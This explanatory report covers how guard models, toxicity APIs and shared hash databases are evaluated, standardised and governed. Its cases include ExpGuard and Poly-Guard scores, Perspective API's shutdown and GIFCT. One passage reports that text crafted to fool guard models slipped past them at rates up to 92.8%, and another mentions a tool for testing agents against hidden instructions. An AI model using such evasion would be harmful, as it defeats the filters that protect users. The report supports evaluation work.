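The best-known attempt at a common list of hazards is the MLCommons taxonomy. Thirteen of Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories match hazards in it, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. Meta added the fourteenth, for abuse of the tools that let a model run code. MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot prompts from twelve hazard categories and grades its answers on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. It has twelve categories rather than thirteen because MLCommons revised its list between versions. AILuminate grades a whole chat system, so a good grade shows only that the model and any filters around it together gave few unsafe answers, not that another filter would do as well in the same place.

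A shared taxonomy does help, because an adopter can write "send specialised advice to a pharmacist" once and keep the rule when changing guards. But developers who start from a common list tend to alter it. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws inspiration from the MLCommons taxonomy but defines 13 categories of its own, including separate ones for controlled substances and unqualified professional advice. The morphine question could fall under either, and a hospital might well want to treat the two differently.

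### Matching the judgments

Kang and colleagues built their test from more than 150 real policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. They extracted over 1,000 rules and, for each rule, had language models write requests that broke it and similar requests that did not. For finance and law, they also had the violating requests reworded to sound well-meaning, which makes these cases hard.

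The main measure, F1, combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100, and one that catches nothing scores 0. On the finance items, the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian scored highest of the 19 guards, at 90.4. The three that scored 0.00 were Azure Content Safety, the smaller ShieldGemma and one of OpenAI's moderation services.

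Much of that spread comes from differences in the categories of harm the guards cover. Google advertises ShieldGemma for four kinds of harm, and insider trading isn't one of them, so a zero in finance may mean only that the guard had no rule to apply. But an adopter who swaps one guard for the other gets the same result, whichever layer caused it.

These figures measure each guard's agreement with the test's answer key, which only sets limits on how often the guards agree with each other. Granite Guardian caught 86.0% of the harmful finance items and Llama Guard 4 caught 60.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a quarter of them. Guards with similar scores can also disagree often. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a finance F1 of 86.5 and caught 77.1% of the harmful items, while a GPT-4o-based set-up called LLM Guard had an F1 of 85.9 and caught 75.6%. Based on the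 published scores, these two could have disagreed on anywhere from 1.5% of the harmful items, if their misses overlapped as much as possible, to 47.3%, if they missed entirely different ones.

*EXPGUARD* also covers medicine, which is more relevant to the hospital. In it, Choi and colleagues tested guards on 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. On medical questions, F1 ranged from 1.0 for two hosted moderation services to 91.2 for their own model, ExpGuard. The table compares some of their results with those of Kang and colleagues for guards tested in both studies.

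| Guard model | Finance (Poly-Guard) | EU privacy law (Poly-Guard) | Medical questions (ExpGuard) | Medical answers (ExpGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 66.4 | 81.0 | 62.8 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 75.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.6 | 32.7 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1.9 | 7.2 | 38.5 | 20.7 |

The ranking changes from column to column. WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by about 12 points on medical questions and loses to it by about 19 on medical answers. A hospital that replaced Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard in both places could therefore improve its input check and damage its output check. A general test would not have revealed this problem. On the harmful prompts of HarmBench, a widely used public benchmark, Choi and colleagues measured 98.7 for WildGuard and 98.9 for Llama Guard 3.

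Specialist knowledge explains some of the gap. One medical item is a request for the steps to give a nutrient enema with parenteral nutrition solutions. It reads like routine nursing, but those solutions are made to go into a vein, and using them in an enema risks infection. A guard that can't interpret the term "parenteral nutrition" has little basis for flagging the request.

Other items look more like differences of opinion. The answer key labels a question about arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit) as harmful, although according to its own explanation the practice is not always illegal. A guard that allowed the question would lose points for a defensible decision. Experts checked only the finance labels, so the medical and legal ones rest on a vote among three language models. Choi and colleagues dropped the 4.8% of generated items for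 which no two models chose the same category. This makes the test cleaner but removes some of the borderline questions on which guards are most likely to disagree.

An update is also a swap, and the new version can be a poor substitute for the old one. In Kang and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of requests that break the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. But average F1 on the policies of Instagram, which Meta owns, rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. The changes may have made sense for Meta, but an adopter who installed each update to improve safety would have lost most of its protection against privacy violations, at least of the kind in this test.

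Averages can mislead a buyer too. Kang and colleagues conclude that size alone does not guarantee better filtering, noting that the smallest Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the larger version, 48.5 against 42.3. But the small model scored between 46.0 and 51.8 in every field, and flipping a coin for each item would score about 50 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

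Guards that agree on ordinary text can perform very differently under attack, so agreement in normal use doesn't show that one can replace another. Kang and colleagues collected harmful items that five of the strongest guards had all flagged, then added text designed to fool the guards. On average, 19.8% of the altered items got past WildGuard and 92.8% got past the larger Granite Guardian.

Published tables can't show how two guards would treat a particular hospital's nurses' questions, so the hospital has to run both for a while and let only the old one block anything. If it replays 20,000 logged questions and the guards disagree on 2%, someone has to read 400 questions, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. Even a small institution can manage that. But the hospital needs the log, and if the old vendor holds it, the vendor can make switching much harder without changing the software.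 A contract that gives the hospital its own records may therefore make switching easier than a common interface would.

### From a policy to a replaceable guard

A newer project tries to make this kind of testing routine. In August 2026, Red Hat announced asago (AI Safety and Governance Orchestration), an open-source project with partners that include Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research and the Alan Turing Institute. It has four planned stages:

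1. Software reads an institution's written policies and maps them to known risks.
2. It generates tests for those risks, specific to the AI system in question, and runs them.
3. It recommends safeguards, such as guard models, for the tests that the system failed.
4. It turns the chosen safeguards into settings that engineers can deploy.

A record is meant to link each clause of the policy to its test and to the control that enforces it. If that works, it would help with differences in how components judge requests, as well as differences in their interfaces. A hospital with the clause "ward staff may ask about doses" could swap in a new guard, rerun the test for that clause, and see whether a nurse still gets an answer.

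Asago is at an early stage. The code available at launch included the policy mapper and a tool for testing agents against hidden instructions. The tests would also be based on a model's interpretation of the policy, so if the mapper misread a clause, the test for that clause would be wrong, and every guard that passed the test would have the same error.

Red Hat writes in *Introducing asago* that "the best outcome for AI safety is one that no single company controls." The licence supports that aim by letting anyone copy and change the code. But the first stage raises a doubt because it maps every policy to the IBM Risk Atlas, a list of AI risks, and reaches other frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, through that list. Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary, as SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026) mentions. If the atlas omitted a harm that matters to a hospital,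 the later stages might not generate a test for it or recommend a guard against it. An adopter could replace the atlas in its own copy, but would then have to maintain the links to the other frameworks.

### How a standard gains legal force

The strongest common ground would be a formal standard, and the EU AI Act gives some standards a special status. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements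 the standard covers.

Companies may still prove compliance in another way, but they then have to make the case themselves. Many will therefore prefer the standard, even if they think its requirements are poorly chosen.

The work is running late. A timeline published by the Council of the European Union shows the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed it up. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but it favours whoever shaped the draft, because companies will build their systems around the first version before the objections are considered.

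The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision. Other standards are further behind: the draft on cybersecurity for AI entered enquiry only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027.

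EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so it does little to make guard models interchangeable. Its history shows that two standards on the same subject may not be interchangeable either. The Commission judged an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's quality-management rules because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for.

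### Who sits on the committee

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. The group claimed that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working papers public.

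The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is reasonable, because a committee without people who had built guard models might demand a test that no working filter could pass, or one so easy that every filter would pass. The Commission also cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

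Outsiders cannot check that figure. The committee's member list omits professional affiliations, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with a large AI company as a client, which is the kind of tie the complainant wants disclosed. A headcount also does not measure influence. A company that can pay three engineers to draft text for two years will shape a standard more than a charity whose one delegate attends when she can. However, the complaint comes from an advocacy group and does not by itself prove that companies shaped any particular clause to their advantage.

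Smaller firms and consumers do have some influence over the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the text from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays ANEC an average of about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. The European Trade Union Confederation gets €366,000. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

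Seven Commission officials observe the committee but cannot vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after citation. These powers can be used only to stop a bad standard, not to improve it, because the Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content. The Commission could issue its own specifications instead, but in February it had no plans to do so. The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open in May 2026, when she wrote to the Commission's president about it (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

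### Control over guards that anyone can replace

Suppose all of this succeeds and the hospital can choose among five guard models with the same interface and categories, and can switch in an afternoon. Its insurer requires a guard that has passed a recognised safety test. The test's owner then adds 200 questions about opioid doses and counts every answer as harmful, and all five developers retrain their models to keep the certificate. The nurse's question is now blocked whichever guard the hospital picks. The test's owner has changed what the hospital runs without its consent, and the hospital would lose its insurance if it switched to a guard without the certificate. The owner therefore meets both halves of the test for control, although it supplies no software.

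A shared taxonomy can have the same effect less visibly. If it merges "controlled substances" with "criminal planning", guards that follow it will give questions about morphine and burglary the same label, and adopters cannot set different rules for the two without going outside the standard.

Whoever writes a test may also give their own product an advantage, even in good faith. On the test that Choi and colleagues wrote, their model ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 8.9 points in judging questions. Its average lead on the public benchmarks was 1.5 points, and in judging answers it was slightly behind. Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist data, which they had produced in much the same way as the test. Its score on their test fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. They built ExpGuard for specialist fields, so it should lead there, and they published the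 data for others to use. But if hospitals had to rely on that test, rivals would be about eight points behind until they trained on similar data.

Competition is still possible over the test itself. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, writes that no common standard exists for evaluating guard models. It made its own comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several guards in the test, but says it did the analysis independently. It also had to write the policy for guards that take one as input, including gpt-oss-safeguard, so their results depend partly on its wording. A hospital could run its own check by testing guards on a few hundred of its past cases, each labeled with the decision its staff would defend, but an insurer or a regulator may not accept one hospital's list as proof.

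## What happened when one company ran a widely shared tool?

The owner of a test used to certify filters can influence filters that others supply, and a vendor can change a hosted filter overnight. Google has had both kinds of power through Perspective API, a free service that other programs can call to score how "toxic" a piece of text is. Jigsaw, a small Google unit, has run the service since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. News sites used it to moderate readers' comments, and AI developers later used it to clean their training data and grade their models.

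*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment, then trained the main model on the combined ratings. A news site's software sends in a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Separate scores cover severe toxicity, threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity.

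Each site decides how to use the score. *El País* used it to warn people before they posted. Other sites could sort comments by score for their moderators, or publish low-scoring ones without review. Jigsaw advised against making decisions based on the scores alone, because such models always make some mistakes.

### Why it spread

By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it: 83 tested it as a detector, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online debate, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. The true number is probably higher, because they could not obtain 57 of the papers they wanted to check.

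Perspective was free, replied in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. A programmer could send it a sentence without preparing the text and get back a single number. The timing also helped, because in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and human moderators could not keep up with the volume. Jigsaw was also associated with Google, had worked with Wikimedia, and had built a moderation tool that the *New York Times* adopted. Hartmann and colleagues argue that these institutions made Perspective credible before anyone had validated it.

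Benchmarks then made Perspective hard to avoid. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 test of how readily language models produce toxic text, used Perspective to score the output, and so did part of HELM, Stanford's running comparison of language models. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with the published results had to use Perspective too, whether or not it was accurate.

Adopters helped to build the tool, but the decision to close it remained Jigsaw's. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw stored the comments it received unless the sender opted out, and that users could send back corrected scores. The *New York Times* shared 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used to train a model that estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject a comment. Other news outlets have used that model on their own readers' comments.

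### Updates that nobody could refuse

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since people keep inventing slurs and disguising old ones. Jigsaw numbered its releases at first, and the sixth version of the toxicity model came out in August 2018. But users could not keep using an earlier version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every change. The same comment might therefore get a different score from one month to the next.

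*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affected RealToxicityPrompts. The test has about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations. Perspective scores the continuations, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. Perspective also scored the prompts themselves, in 2020 or earlier.

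In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same prompts to Perspective again. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, though the drop between those two counts is 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Many of the changes were improvements. The older version gave a score of 0.87 to a plain statement that Semen Padang is an Indonesian football club, and the newer one gave it 0.01. A news site would probably have seen a smaller shift than 46%. The test used equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old scoring range, so it probably contained far more of the older version's false alarms than ordinary comments would.

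The effect on HELM was harder to excuse. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On its main measure, the share of toxic outputs, the scores of 13 models changed, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The least toxic models hardly moved. But rescoring usually lowered older results, so a ranking that mixes scores from different dates tends to favour models added later.

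Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. One method, UDDIA, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its outputs. Rescoring also made UDDIA look worse compared with older methods, because the paper that introduced it had copied those methods' results from an earlier study. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

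### One company's definition of toxicity

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. An adopter could choose a threshold but not a different definition. Hartmann and colleagues doubt the premise that toxic comments make people leave. In one field experiment, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so such posts may keep some readers in a discussion while driving others away. The crowd workers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, whereas the public definition requires both.

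Some researchers broadened the definition further by treating the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility. On tweets from the US Congress, the tool's F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 33 out of 100 at any threshold. These researchers share the blame, since Jigsaw had built the tool for something else.

The scores are also easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled them as if half of all comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate under that assumption, so the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment are 4 to 49, a probability of 7.5%.

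Outsiders found many biases by sending sentences to Perspective and comparing the scores. Hartmann and colleagues list studies in which Perspective over-flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and missed hatred that was only implied. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

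Such tests reveal a bias but not its cause. Perspective might over-flag a dialect because of who the annotators were, what Jigsaw told them, or which comments they saw, and each cause would need a different fix. Jigsaw published its labelling instructions, but not enough about the annotators and data for outsiders to tell which cause was responsible.

Jigsaw itself was in a better position because it could see its training data. Its early model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because words such as "gay" appeared more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Jigsaw could see this pattern, so it added harmless Wikipedia articles containing those words. But Jigsaw chose the list of 51 identity terms it used to measure and correct the problem, and a group missing from the list had no way to add itself.

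### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Perspective's errors could spread further when AI developers used it both before and after training a model. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, described both uses in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), and named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that graded models with it. The full loop has four steps:

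1. The developer scores the training text with Perspective and deletes whatever scores too high.
2. The model learns from what is left.
3. The developer gives the finished model a set of prompts, often from RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective's own scores divide into toxic and non-toxic.
4. Perspective scores the model's answers, and the developer treats low scores as evidence of safety.

Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in African-American English and 2% of other harmless posts (both figures are invented). If a developer uses it to filter training data, the filter deletes those posts, and the model is trained on less of the dialect than it should be. If the developer also uses Perspective to grade the model, it flags harmless answers in the dialect five times as often as other harmless answers. A model that avoids the dialect therefore gets a better grade, and the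 developer has no reason to look for an error.

The opposite error can also go unnoticed. Hateful text that contains no slurs often gets past the filter, so the model may learn to write it, and Perspective then gives the model's output a low toxicity score. A second, independent scorer might catch this. It would help less with the missing dialect, because a toxicity test doesn't check whether a model understands its users.

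Vasserman warned about part of this problem when she said that developers who delete too much may end up with a model that treats "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word. Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that the loop amplifies errors instead of correcting them. The mechanism is plausible, and Google has used Perspective for both filtering and grading, though not necessarily on the same model. But nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claim rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. The survey counts each paper under only one use, so it can't show how many models went through the whole loop.

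### In Jigsaw's defence

Jigsaw's record looks worse partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much. It released descriptions of its models, some of its training data and its own tests for bias, and it ran a public competition to reduce the bias it had found. Hartmann and colleagues admit that this openness is why they could document so many failures, and that closed competitors may be no better. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used 5 million queries to audit five commercial moderation services from outside, including Perspective, and found that such services both over-moderate and under-moderate speech about particular groups.

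Perspective also outperformed academic hate-speech models on real posts, though it still performed poorly. A university project would not necessarily have produced a more accurate tool, and it might not have lasted as long, because research grants are usually too short to maintain a service for a decade.

### Ten requirements for a successor

From Perspective's failures, Hartmann and colleagues derive five technical and five governance requirements for shared measurement tools.

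| Requirement | What it asks for | What went wrong with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical* | | |
| Reproducibility | A citable version for every release, and a record of the model, data and measure used | Old and new scores were not comparable |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider who is speaking, about whom, and what came before | It scored each text in isolation |
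| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | The score reflected only the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language | Quality varied between languages |
| *Governance* | | |
| Independence | Open-source code, no single company in charge, and separation from whatever the tool grades | One company ran it, and developers used it both to filter and to grade |
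| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to audit | Outsiders could not trace its biases |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with the people affected, and a record of their disagreements | One company wrote the definition, and the labels averaged out disagreement |
| Accountability | Continuous audits by outsiders, with published findings and repairs | Some errors went undetected |
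| Sustainability | Several funders, so that none can end the service by leaving | One funder left |

Hartmann and colleagues think seven of the ten apply to any measurement tool. The exceptions are contextuality, which is specific to abusive language, and uncertainty and legitimacy, which matter when people disagree about what the tool measures. They have not tested the list on a successor or estimated what one would cost. They also point out a conflict with privacy, because taking account of who is speaking and publishing who labelled the data both require holding more personal information.

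Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements, reproducibility and validity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written definition, but Hartmann and colleagues object that users track changes to these definitions no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models.

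This criticism seems a little harsh on open-weight guard models. A researcher who stores the weights and a dated copy of the policy can repeat a measurement years later, which no user of Perspective could do. Comparing results across institutions is harder, because institutions that write different definitions are measuring different things. A hospital that only wants to filter its own chatbot can tolerate that, but a benchmark requires a shared definition.

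Other shared projects already meet some of the requirements. EleutherAI's widely used software for testing language models gives each test a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make new results not comparable with old ones. Meta handed its testing platform Dynabench to MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

### Who could leave Perspective

Jigsaw clearly meets the first half of the test for control because it changed the tool without adopters' consent and is now withdrawing it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that "various tools" inspired by Perspective exist. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access or higher limits in February 2026, so existing users had at least ten months to prepare. It does not appear to have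 changed the closing date since then or to have released the models, which Hartmann and colleagues were still requesting in a paper they updated in late August.

Adopters had few of the usual ways to avoid depending on Jigsaw. They could not refuse an update, because Jigsaw did not keep old versions available. They also could not host the service themselves or fork it, because Google kept the production models. Jigsaw's 2021 announcement called Perspective "open source", but the code that Jigsaw lists consists of programs that use the service and examples of the tools behind its models. Detoxify is the closest thing to a fork, but it covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen.

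The remaining option was to replace the tool, which is fairly easy for a forum or news site. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, administrators who asked about the closure were advised to use a general language model instead. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites several studies in which proprietary language models detected harmful content more accurately than existing commercial tools. A site that switches has to choose a new threshold and check the results, but it doesn't need its new scores to match those from 2019. Jigsaw therefore had little control over such a site.

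One administrator on the Discourse forum complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for his community, and another user told him to try the current version. If he switches, he will still depend on a service that Google hosts and can change or withdraw.

Researchers have more trouble switching tools than forums do. To find out whether online debate has become more toxic since 2019, or whether a new model is less toxic than one graded in 2022, they need old and new scores from the same tool. They can rescore the old text with a replacement if the text survives, but that means redoing part of the earlier study. Without the text, they can no longer make the comparison. Jigsaw therefore had much more control over these researchers than over the forums, although both used the same free service.

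To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They published the scores with record numbers instead of the texts, so users have to find the original datasets, some of which may now be incomplete. Developers of a new tool will be able to use the archive to check how closely their tool agrees with the final version of Perspective on those texts. The archive doesn't include the scores that earlier versions would have given, or scores for anything written after the service closes.

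## What happened when a few companies ran a shared database?

Jigsaw could shut Perspective down because it had no partners to persuade. Shared ownership should make that harder. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube began testing this idea in 2016, when they set up a common database for recognising terrorist images and videos. The database has survived the departure of Twitter, now called X. But critics worry that a few companies acting together may be no easier to hold to account than one.

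### Matching a file against a list

The database stores fingerprints of files, called hashes, and not the files themselves. It works in five steps:

1. A video site finds a film of a beheading, and its staff judge it to be terrorist propaganda.
2. Software turns the film into a hash, from which nobody can rebuild the film.
3. The site adds the hash to the shared list, with a label.
4. Someone uploads the film to a second site, which computes a hash of the upload and finds it on the list.
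5. The second site decides under its own rules whether to remove the film, restrict it or leave it up.

An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different number. People who spread propaganda crop it, add a border or save it at lower quality, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

Suppose a perceptual hash consists of 64 ones and zeros, each recording whether one patch of a shrunken grey copy of the picture is lighter than the next. A re-saved copy might differ from the original in three places, and an unrelated picture in about 32. If the software accepts up to ten differences as a match, two unrelated pictures match by chance about once in 100 million comparisons. But the software compares each upload with every hash on the list, so if the list holds 2.4 million hashes, about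 24,000 of every million harmless uploads would match at least one.

Allowing only five differences cuts that to about one in a million, but lets more of the altered copies through. The calculation treats each digit as a coin toss. Real pictures are less random, and real systems use longer hashes to make chance matches rarer. Because some matches happen by chance, a growing list can produce more false matches even if nobody adds anything by mistake.

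The shared database was modelled on earlier work in child protection. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of hashes that platforms can use. Microsoft controls the PhotoDNA software but does not decide what goes on those lists. The foundation's analysts choose what to add to its list by comparing each image with British law.

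The law doesn't settle every case. In 2008 the foundation added a Wikipedia page to its separate list of web addresses to block, because the page showed an album cover with a naked girl. The foundation reversed the decision within days, after a public argument. People could argue about it because they knew what the law prohibited and could see which page had disappeared.

### From a joint project to GIFCT

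The companies started the terrorism database partly under outside pressure. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025) describes growing pressure in 2016 from the EU, a UN counter-terrorism body, the G7 and the Five Eyes governments as propaganda from the Islamic State (ISIS) spread. The four companies launched the database that December. In June 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to run it and to share what they knew.

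In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. Within 48 hours the shared database held more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. GIFCT became an independent non-profit in 2020, with the four founding companies as its Operating Board. Fink and Saltman both work for GIFCT, so their history is an insider account.

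At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members and its database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to the *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. The hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), or about six hashes per item. In its report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) also counted 408,000 items, although the database has since grown by about 123,500 hashes. Either nearly all the new hashes are variants of items already in the database, or GIFCT reused the old count.

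Not all GIFCT members use the database. The 2025 report lists 23 members that have connected to the database or are connecting to it, and seven of those belong to the corporate groups of the three remaining founders (Facebook, Instagram and Meta, for example, are listed separately). *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, from the newsletter newpublic, gave TikTok and the video host Streamable as examples of platforms outside GIFCT. Both have since joined, but neither is among the 23.

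### Who has the votes

GIFCT's *Governance* describes a board of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two companies that the members elect each year. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats for 2026, and Meta chairs the board.

X was still on GIFCT's board in August 2024. That month Khaleej Times, citing the *Sunday Times*, reported that GIFCT members thought this undermined the group's credibility, amid concern about posts by Hamas on X. X was no longer on the board by July 2025, when GIFCT published its report for 2024. GIFCT says that X ended its membership in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", which doesn't rule out that the complaints played a part.

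GIFCT's description of the board gives no voting rule. The table shows how three possible rules would work with all five seats filled.

| Rule | Votes needed | Can the three founders pass a decision alone? | Can the two elected members block one? | Can one company block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Two-thirds | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Unanimity | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

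Under a simple majority, no company can force a decision by itself, but the three founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, can together outvote the elected members, Discord and Twitch. Under a two-thirds rule, the founders would also need one elected member's vote. But GIFCT may fill "up to two" elected seats, and if one were empty, the founders' three votes out of four would be enough. The elected companies must also stand for re-election every year, which the founders don't have to do.

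In its 2021 report, *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, the non-profit consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) called a board of four founders "not a sustainable model" for the longer term. BSR recommended that GIFCT consider switching in two years to a system in which different kinds of stakeholder make the decisions. GIFCT revised its bylaws in 2024, and its members elected Discord and Twitch to the board in December 2025. GIFCT (2025) presented the election as a response to BSR's advice. The election widened the board, but technology companies still hold all five votes.

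Money may give a founder more influence than its one vote, because the board provides GIFCT's operating budget and a founder could threaten to stop paying. GIFCT made membership dues compulsory in 2025, partly to make its finances more sustainable. It received $3.76 million that year and spent $3.24 million, so X's departure did not leave it short of money. Perspective's closure shows the risk of relying on a single funder. Only about $216,000 of GIFCT's spending, or under 7%, went to the database and responding to attacks.

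### The "content cartel" objection

Legal scholar Evelyn Douek gave the best-known criticism its name in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). In an ordinary cartel, companies that should compete agree on prices. Douek argued that platforms were making similar agreements about what people may say online, without adequate outside oversight. When several companies act on a shared list, users can't tell whom to blame for the original judgment, and fewer other platforms might still allow the post. Smaller platforms also end up applying the standards of larger ones. The arrangement can look more legitimate than it is, because many companies seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

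Douek accepted that some cooperation is valuable, particularly for small platforms with few staff, and asked for better oversight. GIFCT mainly answers by pointing to the last of the five steps, in which each member decides for itself what to do about a match, so adding a hash does not remove anything from another member's site.

In February 2020, 18 human rights and civil liberties groups questioned that answer. Their letter to the founders, which CDT (2020) published with a follow-up from July, predicted that small companies would use the database to remove matches automatically because they could not afford to review each one. Those companies are formally free to decide but have little practical ability to do so, like a school that may rewrite a default policy but has no one to write it. newpublic makes the opposite complaint, that GIFCT cannot enforce removal and gives its members an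 excuse for inaction. Both criticisms can be right, since a large platform may ignore matches while a small one deletes them all.

#### A list that outsiders cannot see

The letter also objected that nobody outside the member companies could tell what was on the list. A hash doesn't reveal what the file shows, and publishing the files would spread the propaganda. Human rights groups worried in particular about evidence of war crimes. An armed group might film an execution and post it to recruit followers, and a Syrian archive might upload the same film to help prosecutors. Both files would produce the same hash, because a hash depends only on a file's contents, not on why someone posted it. This hardly matters for images of child abuse, which are illegal to share in nearly any context, but whether a film of a war crime should be removed may depend entirely on the context.

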